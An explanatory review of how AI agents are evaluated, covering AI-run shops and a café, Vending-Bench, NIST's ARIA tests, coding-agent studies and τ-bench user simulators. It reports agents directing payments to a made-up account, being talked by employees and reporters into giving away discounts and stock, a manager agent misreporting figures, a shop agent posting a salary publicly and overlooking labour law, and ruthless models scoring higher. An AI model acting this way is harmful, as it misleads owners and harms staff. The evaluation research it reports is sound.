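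The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful ones. But the shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that the agent made too many mistakes to run it successfully. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

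The agent took its largest loss on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent bought a large number and priced them below cost. Employees also talked it into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all customers were employees. The agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

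Some of these mistakes could have happened in a simulation. An agent that doesn't check what an item costs will lose money with simulated customers too. The surge in demand for tungsten cubes is stronger evidence for trials with real users, because it came from bored or curious colleagues encouraging each other, and few benchmark designers would have written that behavior into a simulated customer.

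For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave the agent a web browser, a customer database, and inventory records that showed what it had paid for each item. They also told it to research the price and delivery time before promising either, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Prices and waiting times increased but became more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

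A second agent, added as a manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000, then miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. A deployer who uses one agent to approve another's actions should expect a similar problem.

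It is hard to say which change made the shop profitable, because the model, tools and instructions all changed and the team kept adjusting the set-up throughout. The customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may partly explain the better results.

The agents still made basic legal mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. The shopkeeper offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

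Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Months of improving results in one office were a poor guide to how the agent would perform in another, where the customers were new and determined to get things for free.

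### The shop and the café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had $100,000 and instructions to make a profit, although the founders didn't expect one. They told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they wanted to learn what the agent could handle and use the results to improve benchmarks.

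The agent designed the shop, chose the stock and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it also failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had trouble with permits. Later it approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the agent also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, which limits the harm from the agent's decisions but didn't protect the employee's privacy. Trials with real people always carry some risk of this kind.

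After five months, about $60,000 of the money was left. Revenue was about $20,000, and the AI model alone had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs pays the model's developer and the staff, so the shop's bank balance may not show the whole loss. Entrepreneur, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, which is hard to reconcile with $60,000 remaining a month later. Kapoor and colleagues complain that accounts of such projects often come only from the experimenters, with little independent checking. Journalists did visit this shop, but their figures are difficult to compare without published financial accounts.

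The café opened in Stockholm the same month, run by Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit into the text it could process at one time.

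Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that the café spent about $38,000 under Gemini and took in $9,000. Andon Labs then switched to GPT-5.5, which ordered less. In November, the café was still unprofitable, and on many days the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

These losses don't show that a person would have done better. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and the San Francisco shop's rent is $7,500 a month. Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, whereas randomised trials of coding tools compare work done with and without the tool.

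Employees also make the agents look more capable than they are. When the café's agent missed the deadline for ordering bread, the staff bought baked goods at a supermarket. In an interview that Slashdot quotes, a clerk at the gift shop said, "It's almost like I'm running the store." A company that judged the shop's agent only by whether the shop opened each morning would credit it with the clerk's work.

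### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation of the business, before the office shop opened. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Simulated sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

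In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the simulation with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-5.5, which later ran the café, ended its simulated year with $7,524. That result was a very poor predictor of the café's profit, but the gap reflects differences between the two businesses as much as problems with the simulation. The café has employees, fresh food and few customers, while the simulated vending machine has no employees or fresh food, and a preset formula determines demand. The office machines are a closer match, and they have done better with newer models, as the simulated business generally has.

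Andon Labs has used its experience with real machines to make the simulation harder. Suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. But under the agent's instructions, its bank balance is still all that counts. According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. In a shop with employees, ruthlessness could mean breaking labour law, so a model with a higher Vending-Bench score could be a worse employer. Andon Labs has already had to step in several times because Luna overlooked labour law.

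### NIST's three kinds of test

NIST takes a more formal approach in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that tests the same application in three ways. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts to check whether the application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules, and in field testing, people use it normally. In GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Przybocki says human testers can help reveal effects "not known ahead of time".

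Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots, so the pilot is more useful for comparing test methods than as evidence about agents. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning a trip. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

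Experts annotated 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined these into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
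| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because they did different tasks, but the three methods gave very different results for each application. The fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television chatbot look safer than field testing did, and made the meal planner look more than twice as risky. The television chatbot's risk score was higher in ordinary use than under deliberate attack.

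The small number of fixed prompts may explain part of the disagreement. There were only three for television, five for trips and eight for meals, including an odd request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Results from a larger and more natural set might have matched the field tests better.

Testers and experts also disagreed. In field testing, the trip planner's risk score was 3.06 based on the experts' labels and 1.67 based on the testers' answers. For the meal planner, the scores were 3.56 and 2.03. Testers were harsher than the experts only on the television chatbot. The two groups answered different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a plausible reason for the gap is that someone planning a trip may not realise a landmark doesn't exist until they try to visit it. A company that relies on complaints to decide when to stop a trial may therefore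 stop too late.

Even the experts found some failures hard to identify. In their first round of annotations, before calibration, 111 of their 741 answers on whether an application had broken one of its rules were "unable to determine". A company that defines incidents vaguely will have the same trouble with its log.

Conditions in ARIA's field tests still differed considerably from deployment. The instructions asked people to suppose that they wanted to plan a trip or a meal, and NIST calls the conditions "pseudo-real world". The tests can therefore show how people talk to an application, but not what happens when they act on its advice.

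### A trial in Nairobi clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) came closer to deployment in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which tested a language model tool at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool checked clinicians' notes and decisions during visits and warned them about possible errors. It was an adviser rather than an agent, because the clinicians decided what to do. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study.

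The study covered 39,849 patient visits, some handled by clinicians with the tool and some by clinicians without it. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Unlike Andon Labs' shops, this trial had a comparison group and judges who didn't work with the tool, so it is much stronger evidence that the tool made a difference. But the results depended on fitting the tool into the clinics' routine and encouraging clinicians to use it, so a clinic that only installs the software may see less benefit.

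### Sites that volunteer

The main objection to relying on pilots is that the organisations that agree to a pilot tend to be unusual and to give it unusual attention.

Hunt Allcott (2015) documented the effect of unusual sites in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, a study of an energy-saving programme in the United States. The company Opower worked with electricity utilities to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The programme ran as 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Because the letters went to randomly chosen households, each trial gave a sound estimate of their effect at its own site.

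Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict how well the letters would work at the next 101. The ten trials were well run, but the predictions were substantially too high because of where the trials took place. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Utilities had also started with households that used a lot of energy, so the effect shrank as they expanded to others.

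The same thing could easily happen with agents. Let $Y$ be the agent's success rate at a site, and let $V$ be 1 if the site volunteers for a pilot and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the average at volunteer sites and the average at all sites is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid V=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,Y)}{\Pr(V=1)}.$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have tidy records, and the agent resolves 80% of requests there. It resolves 50% at the other 80 companies, so the overall average is 56%. If ten of the tidy companies and five of the untidy ones volunteer for pilots, the average across the pilots will be 70%. Running the pilots for longer would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 56%.

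An evaluator who knows which companies have tidy records can correct the error by reweighting, as with a benchmark's task mix, but this may not be enough. Allcott's predictions were too high even with detailed data on the households. It is safer to deliberately recruit sites that differ, including some with bad records and reluctant staff, though this costs more and the reluctant sites may refuse.

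Randomised rollout avoids the problem within a single organisation. A chain that plans to use an agent in all 40 of its branches can draw lots to decide which branches start each month, and the branches still waiting serve as the comparison group. The draw also prevents enthusiastic managers from choosing to go first. The results apply to the whole chain, though not necessarily to a competitor.

During a pilot, engineers read the logs every day, and employees know that management is watching. To test whether this extra attention affects the results, the chain could give half of its branches, chosen at random, only the support they would get after the pilot. If the agent does much worse in those branches, the pilot's results depend on the extra help.

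Attention from users can also make an agent look worse. Anthropic's employees tried to make the shopkeeper misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and most office workers probably wouldn't try so hard. The first version of the shop might have done better in an ordinary office.

In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a system that lets other people hand their businesses over to agents. Part of the aim is to learn from many more fields than the company could enter itself. But users have to join a waiting list, so they too are volunteers. Their results will be more useful as a forecast if Andon Labs also reports on the businesses that try Pion and give up.

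## Does passing the tests mean the work is useful?

People who argue about benchmarks and pilots often define success differently. A coding agent's change may pass every test, but the program's maintainers may still reject it. Even if they accept it, directing the agent may have taken the developer longer than writing the code by hand. And a quick, sound change is useful only once it reaches users who want it. Researchers have measured each of these outcomes in software, but in separate studies with different developers and agents.

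### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI no longer uses to measure coding ability, counts a bug as fixed when the agent's code passes the project's unit tests. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and colleagues at METR compared the test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into a project. They recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library; one from Sphinx, a documentation tool; and one from pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and said whether they would accept each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

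Almost all of these changes had passed the tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, which could have misclassified some good work. To check, it asked maintainers to review 31 failed changes, covering 27 bugs. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those bugs.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. An agent whose changes were all as good as the human ones would therefore get about 68% of them accepted, and METR rescaled the results so that this level counts as 100%:

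$$\text{adjusted acceptance}=\frac{\text{share of the agent's changes accepted}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted acceptance is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

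The size of the gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 human changes, the true figure could easily be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since a single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, the study can't show whether the project or that maintainer was unusually strict.

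The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some rejected changes had passed the tests even though they introduced new bugs, broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original bug. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to detect. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in code quality, where the older model had failed the tests. A maintainer can often fix poor style in a few minutes, so the acceptance rate alone understates progress.

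Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the trend is based on only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one it didn't class as state of the art on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores.

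METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its work, whereas human programmers usually respond to reviewers' comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is now well behind the best. Joel Becker, one of METR's researchers on the study, argues that agents can quickly close even a large gap if their capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The 24-point gap is good evidence that test scores overstated how often those agents' first drafts were ready to use, but it is a poor estimate of the gap for an agent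 released today.

### Whether developers save time

METR also ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 to test whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Many people had expected the tools to save time, because leading models at the time could already fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

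That result applies to the tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out that it made no difference.

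The estimates are probably too low, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

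An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time needed for 80 of them and 80% for the other 20. The average saving is 20%. If the developer submits only the 80 tasks on which AI helps little, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully they assign those tasks.

Task time has also become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Others said that using AI changed the quality of their code, the amount of documentation they wrote, or the types of task they attempted. METR considers its figures only very weak evidence of how much faster AI now makes these developers, though it thinks they are faster than in early 2025. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late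 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. In this design, participants don't have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks. But it compares two models instead of measuring the benefit of AI as a whole, and its single task, like a benchmark task, has an outcome that a computer can easily measure.

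### Doubling output at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened when a mid-sized software company adopted AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it means accepting it. The study covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the average in early 2025.

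AI may not have caused all of this increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred model is roughly

$$\log y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta_1A_{it}+\beta_2\log(1+C_{i,t-1})+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opened in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between developers, and $\lambda_t$ for anything that affected the whole company that month. $A_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used AI, $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation the model doesn't explain. At the usage levels of April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and $e^{0.38}\approx1.46$. He and colleagues therefore use 46%, not 109%, as their main estimate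 of the increase.

Even this estimate may be too high, because developers chose how much to use AI, and productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither of them significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that developers later undid stayed flat. These results look much better than the maintainers' verdict in METR's study, but the company had changed how it reviewed code. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before and only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

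| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of changes no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The merge rate may have held up because the code was good, or because reviewers with twice the workload became more lenient. The low rate of undone changes is better evidence of quality, since it depends on what happened after the merge. But it misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

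Other projects also merge AI-assisted code with little human scrutiny. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed AI-written changes 8.1 percentage points less often than other changes. Weighting the results by contributor removed the difference, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

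He and colleagues regard their estimate as closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company had keen managers and no limit on AI spending. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain why METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects, found that AI saved no time.

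### From more code to more products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains further, from lines of code to finished releases, among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared the changes in their output. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while an interactive agent edits files under the developer's supervision.

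| Output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that successive tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because only the first includes agents that work unsupervised, which can't issue releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

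To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies output at one stage by $G_{s-1}$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

$$G_s=\big[\theta\,G_{s-1}^{\,\rho}+(1-\theta)\big]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ reflects how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and $\sigma$ how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with $\theta=0.75$ and $\sigma=0.25$, which gives $\rho=-3$. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts that the number of files changed should grow by a factor of

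$$\big[0.75\times3.28^{-3}+0.25\big]^{-1/3}\approx1.55.$$

The observed factor was 1.51. With these parameters, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by a factor of only $0.25^{-1/3}\approx1.59$, because someone still has to check and combine the code.

The model is simplified, and Demirer and colleagues treat the estimates as suggestive. Interactive agents raised output at the middle stages by more than the model predicts, probably because they also help with those stages. The bottleneck can therefore move as agents take over more of the work.

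Part of the apparent effect of AI could come from developers adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run, though Docker itself may have made them more productive. The number of releases also doesn't reflect what each release contains. A team that puts twice as many improvements into each monthly release has done more for its users without issuing more releases.

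Data from app stores come closer to measuring the benefit to users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people didn't find them. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may be useful.

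### Separating the grader from the organisation

If a benchmark replaced its unit tests with a perfect imitation of a project's maintainers, the 24-point gap in METR's study would disappear, because the score would now measure acceptance. But the company in He and colleagues' study would still have too few reviewers, and GitHub's developers would still issue only 30% more releases. Only a change in the agents or in the way people work with them can fix those two problems.

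Some of METR's gap also comes from how METR and the benchmark ran the agents, rather than from the grader. The agents would probably have had more changes accepted if they could have revised their work, as they can in an ordinary company.

Weak graders can also worsen an organisation's code review bottleneck. METR's unadjusted figures imply that maintainers would accept about 40% of the agents' changes that passed the tests, so they would read about 2.5 such changes for each one they accepted. They would read about 1.5 human changes for each one accepted, though those had already been reviewed once. A company that uses tests to decide which changes to review may therefore spend much of the time it saved reviewing code that it then rejects.

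Research at Anthropic is another example of the difference between one person's speed and an organisation's. In informal polls in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It gave the polls little weight, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Readers can't check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also relies on benchmark results, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become.

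Multiplying the figures from these studies would not give a sound estimate of how much benefit a benchmark point brings, because they come from different agents, developers and years. They don't form the kind of matched chain that Reynolds asks for. A company could build one from its own records by following the same changes from the tests through review to release, and counting the hours people spent on them at each stage.

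### How far the lesson carries beyond software

Software is unusually easy to study because programmers' tools record who wrote a change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later removed it. Generative AI has also advanced furthest in software, so Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields. METR suspects that benchmarks of other professional work, such as GDPval-AA, overstate usefulness in a similar way, but it hasn't tested this.

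The difference between passing and being useful should appear wherever a grader checks only part of what the recipient wants. For example, a program can confirm that a financial model's totals are correct, but a client may reject the model because its assumptions are unrealistic. The size of the difference will depend on the work, and METR's study gives no reason to expect 24 points elsewhere.

How an organisation affects the usefulness of an agent's work depends on how many human steps follow that work. A law firm whose agent drafts contracts in minutes still needs a lawyer to read them and the other side to agree, so it may not complete many more deals. When an agent issues refunds, almost no human steps follow, so customers benefit directly from its speed, but nobody catches its mistakes before the money leaves the account.

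Even when AI helps people release more products, how much users benefit can differ between similar markets. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Readers still seem to have gained, because many niche titles each found a small audience. AI had also made apps much cheaper to produce, but the new apps did not lead to a similar gain in total use.

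## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Most benchmarks for coding agents leave out users. A customer service agent has to find out what the customer wants, explain the rules and get consent before it changes anything, so its benchmarks need a user. Usually a language model plays the customer, which means the score depends on that model as well as the one being tested.

### How τ-bench works

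Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set the pattern with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each business has a database of invented customers and orders, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A task runs as follows:

1. The user simulator gets a private instruction that says who the customer is and what they want. The agent never sees it.
2. At each turn, the agent either writes to the customer or uses a tool, up to a limit of 30 actions. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its use of tools.
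3. The conversation ends when the simulator writes a stop marker.
4. A program compares the final database with the one the task's authors expect. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed.

The two checks each give 0 or 1, and the grade is their product:

$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}.$$

This grader works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues kept rewriting the instructions until they found no ambiguity left. The benchmark also needs customers who know what they want and stick to it, because if a customer changed their mind halfway through, the agent could fail for doing what the customer asked.

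The simulator affects the score because it controls what the agent learns and when, which proposals are approved, and when the conversation ends. It probably also affects consistency measures such as pass^k. In the original experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely next word, while the simulator ran at temperature 1. Much of the variation between attempts at the same task must therefore have started with the simulated customer's wording.

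### One task with two customers

In one of the shop's tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She wants to know how much each option would save and prefers the one that saves more. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and tell her both amounts.

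The following two conversations are invented. A cooperative simulator opens with its name, its postcode and both requests. The agent looks up the order, explains that the policy allows only one of the requests, and gives the two amounts. The simulator chooses the return and confirms it, and the agent passes.

A busy person with the same goals writes only that they want a cheaper bed and chair. The agent asks for a name and postcode, finds the cheapest versions, gets a one-word approval and makes the exchange. Then the person mentions the bottle. The agent can't change the order again, and the person leaves $12.40 worse off than they should be. The agent fails both checks because the database is wrong and it never mentioned $54.04.

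A better agent would have warned the customer that the order allowed only one change and asked whether they wanted anything else. The first conversation can't reveal this weakness, and neither can any other in which the simulated customer follows the benchmark's instruction to "Mention the two things together".

### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

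The User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100, measures how closely each simulator resembled people. The table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, and for groups of people compared with one another.

| Component | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | How much customers reveal, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
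| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The first four components consist of simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If the value is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

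$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. The outcome component is $100\times(1-\text{ECE})$, where ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. If $w_b$ is the share of tasks at difficulty level $b$, and $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the success rates with the simulator and with people, then

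$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b w_b\,|s_b-h_b|.$$

The ratings component is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's and people's survey answers, as a percentage of the scale.

The index is a rough guide. It heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviours. In one comparison, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so it scored 0 on that measure, though few readers would notice the difference. The index also compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if none of its conversations looked human. All 31 models are older than today's strongest, but a newer model wouldn't necessarily do better. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

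The differences in behaviour are easier to interpret. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Simulators tended to write polite, complete sentences and to give details before the agent asked for them. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, finished in three turns, while the person took eight, sent fragments such as a name and postcode, and wasn't sure which order it was. When something went wrong, simulators often suggested another approach where a person would complain or repeat the request. This evidence is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words across whole conversations without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

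Simulators also tend to rate agents more generously than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. People may not have been right each time, since a customer who gets a refund against the rules may well be satisfied.

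### Whether simulators make the test easier

Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that simulators create an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above those with people, but their results are more mixed. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%, but all four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour gave a lower one. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious in the current version's conclusion, where they write only that the differences in behaviour "can change how often the agent succeeds".

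The 14-point gap also comes from the most lenient of the 31 simulators. With 495 human conversations, the standard error of the 63.6% result with people is at least 2 points, so a simulator that gives 66% may be no easier for agents than people are.

The low rates with specialised simulators have two possible explanations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, cites work in which models trained on real users' messages substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance, and attributes this to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models in their study were simply bad at following the complex instructions. A simulator that fails to provide its order number, for example, makes the test harder without making it more realistic. The models' poor scores on the index support this second explanation.

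It is also unclear which behaviours make the test easier. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when customers volunteer everything, the agent doesn't have to ask. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested this indirectly with seven simulators and a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from a later version of τ-bench. The simulator broke its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations, and the most common violation across all conversations was giving information too early. Yet the agent did about equally well whether or not this happened, although successful conversations with early disclosure involved about one fewer tool call on average. Early disclosure therefore changes what the test measures more than it changes the score, which matters if a developer also uses the conversations for training.

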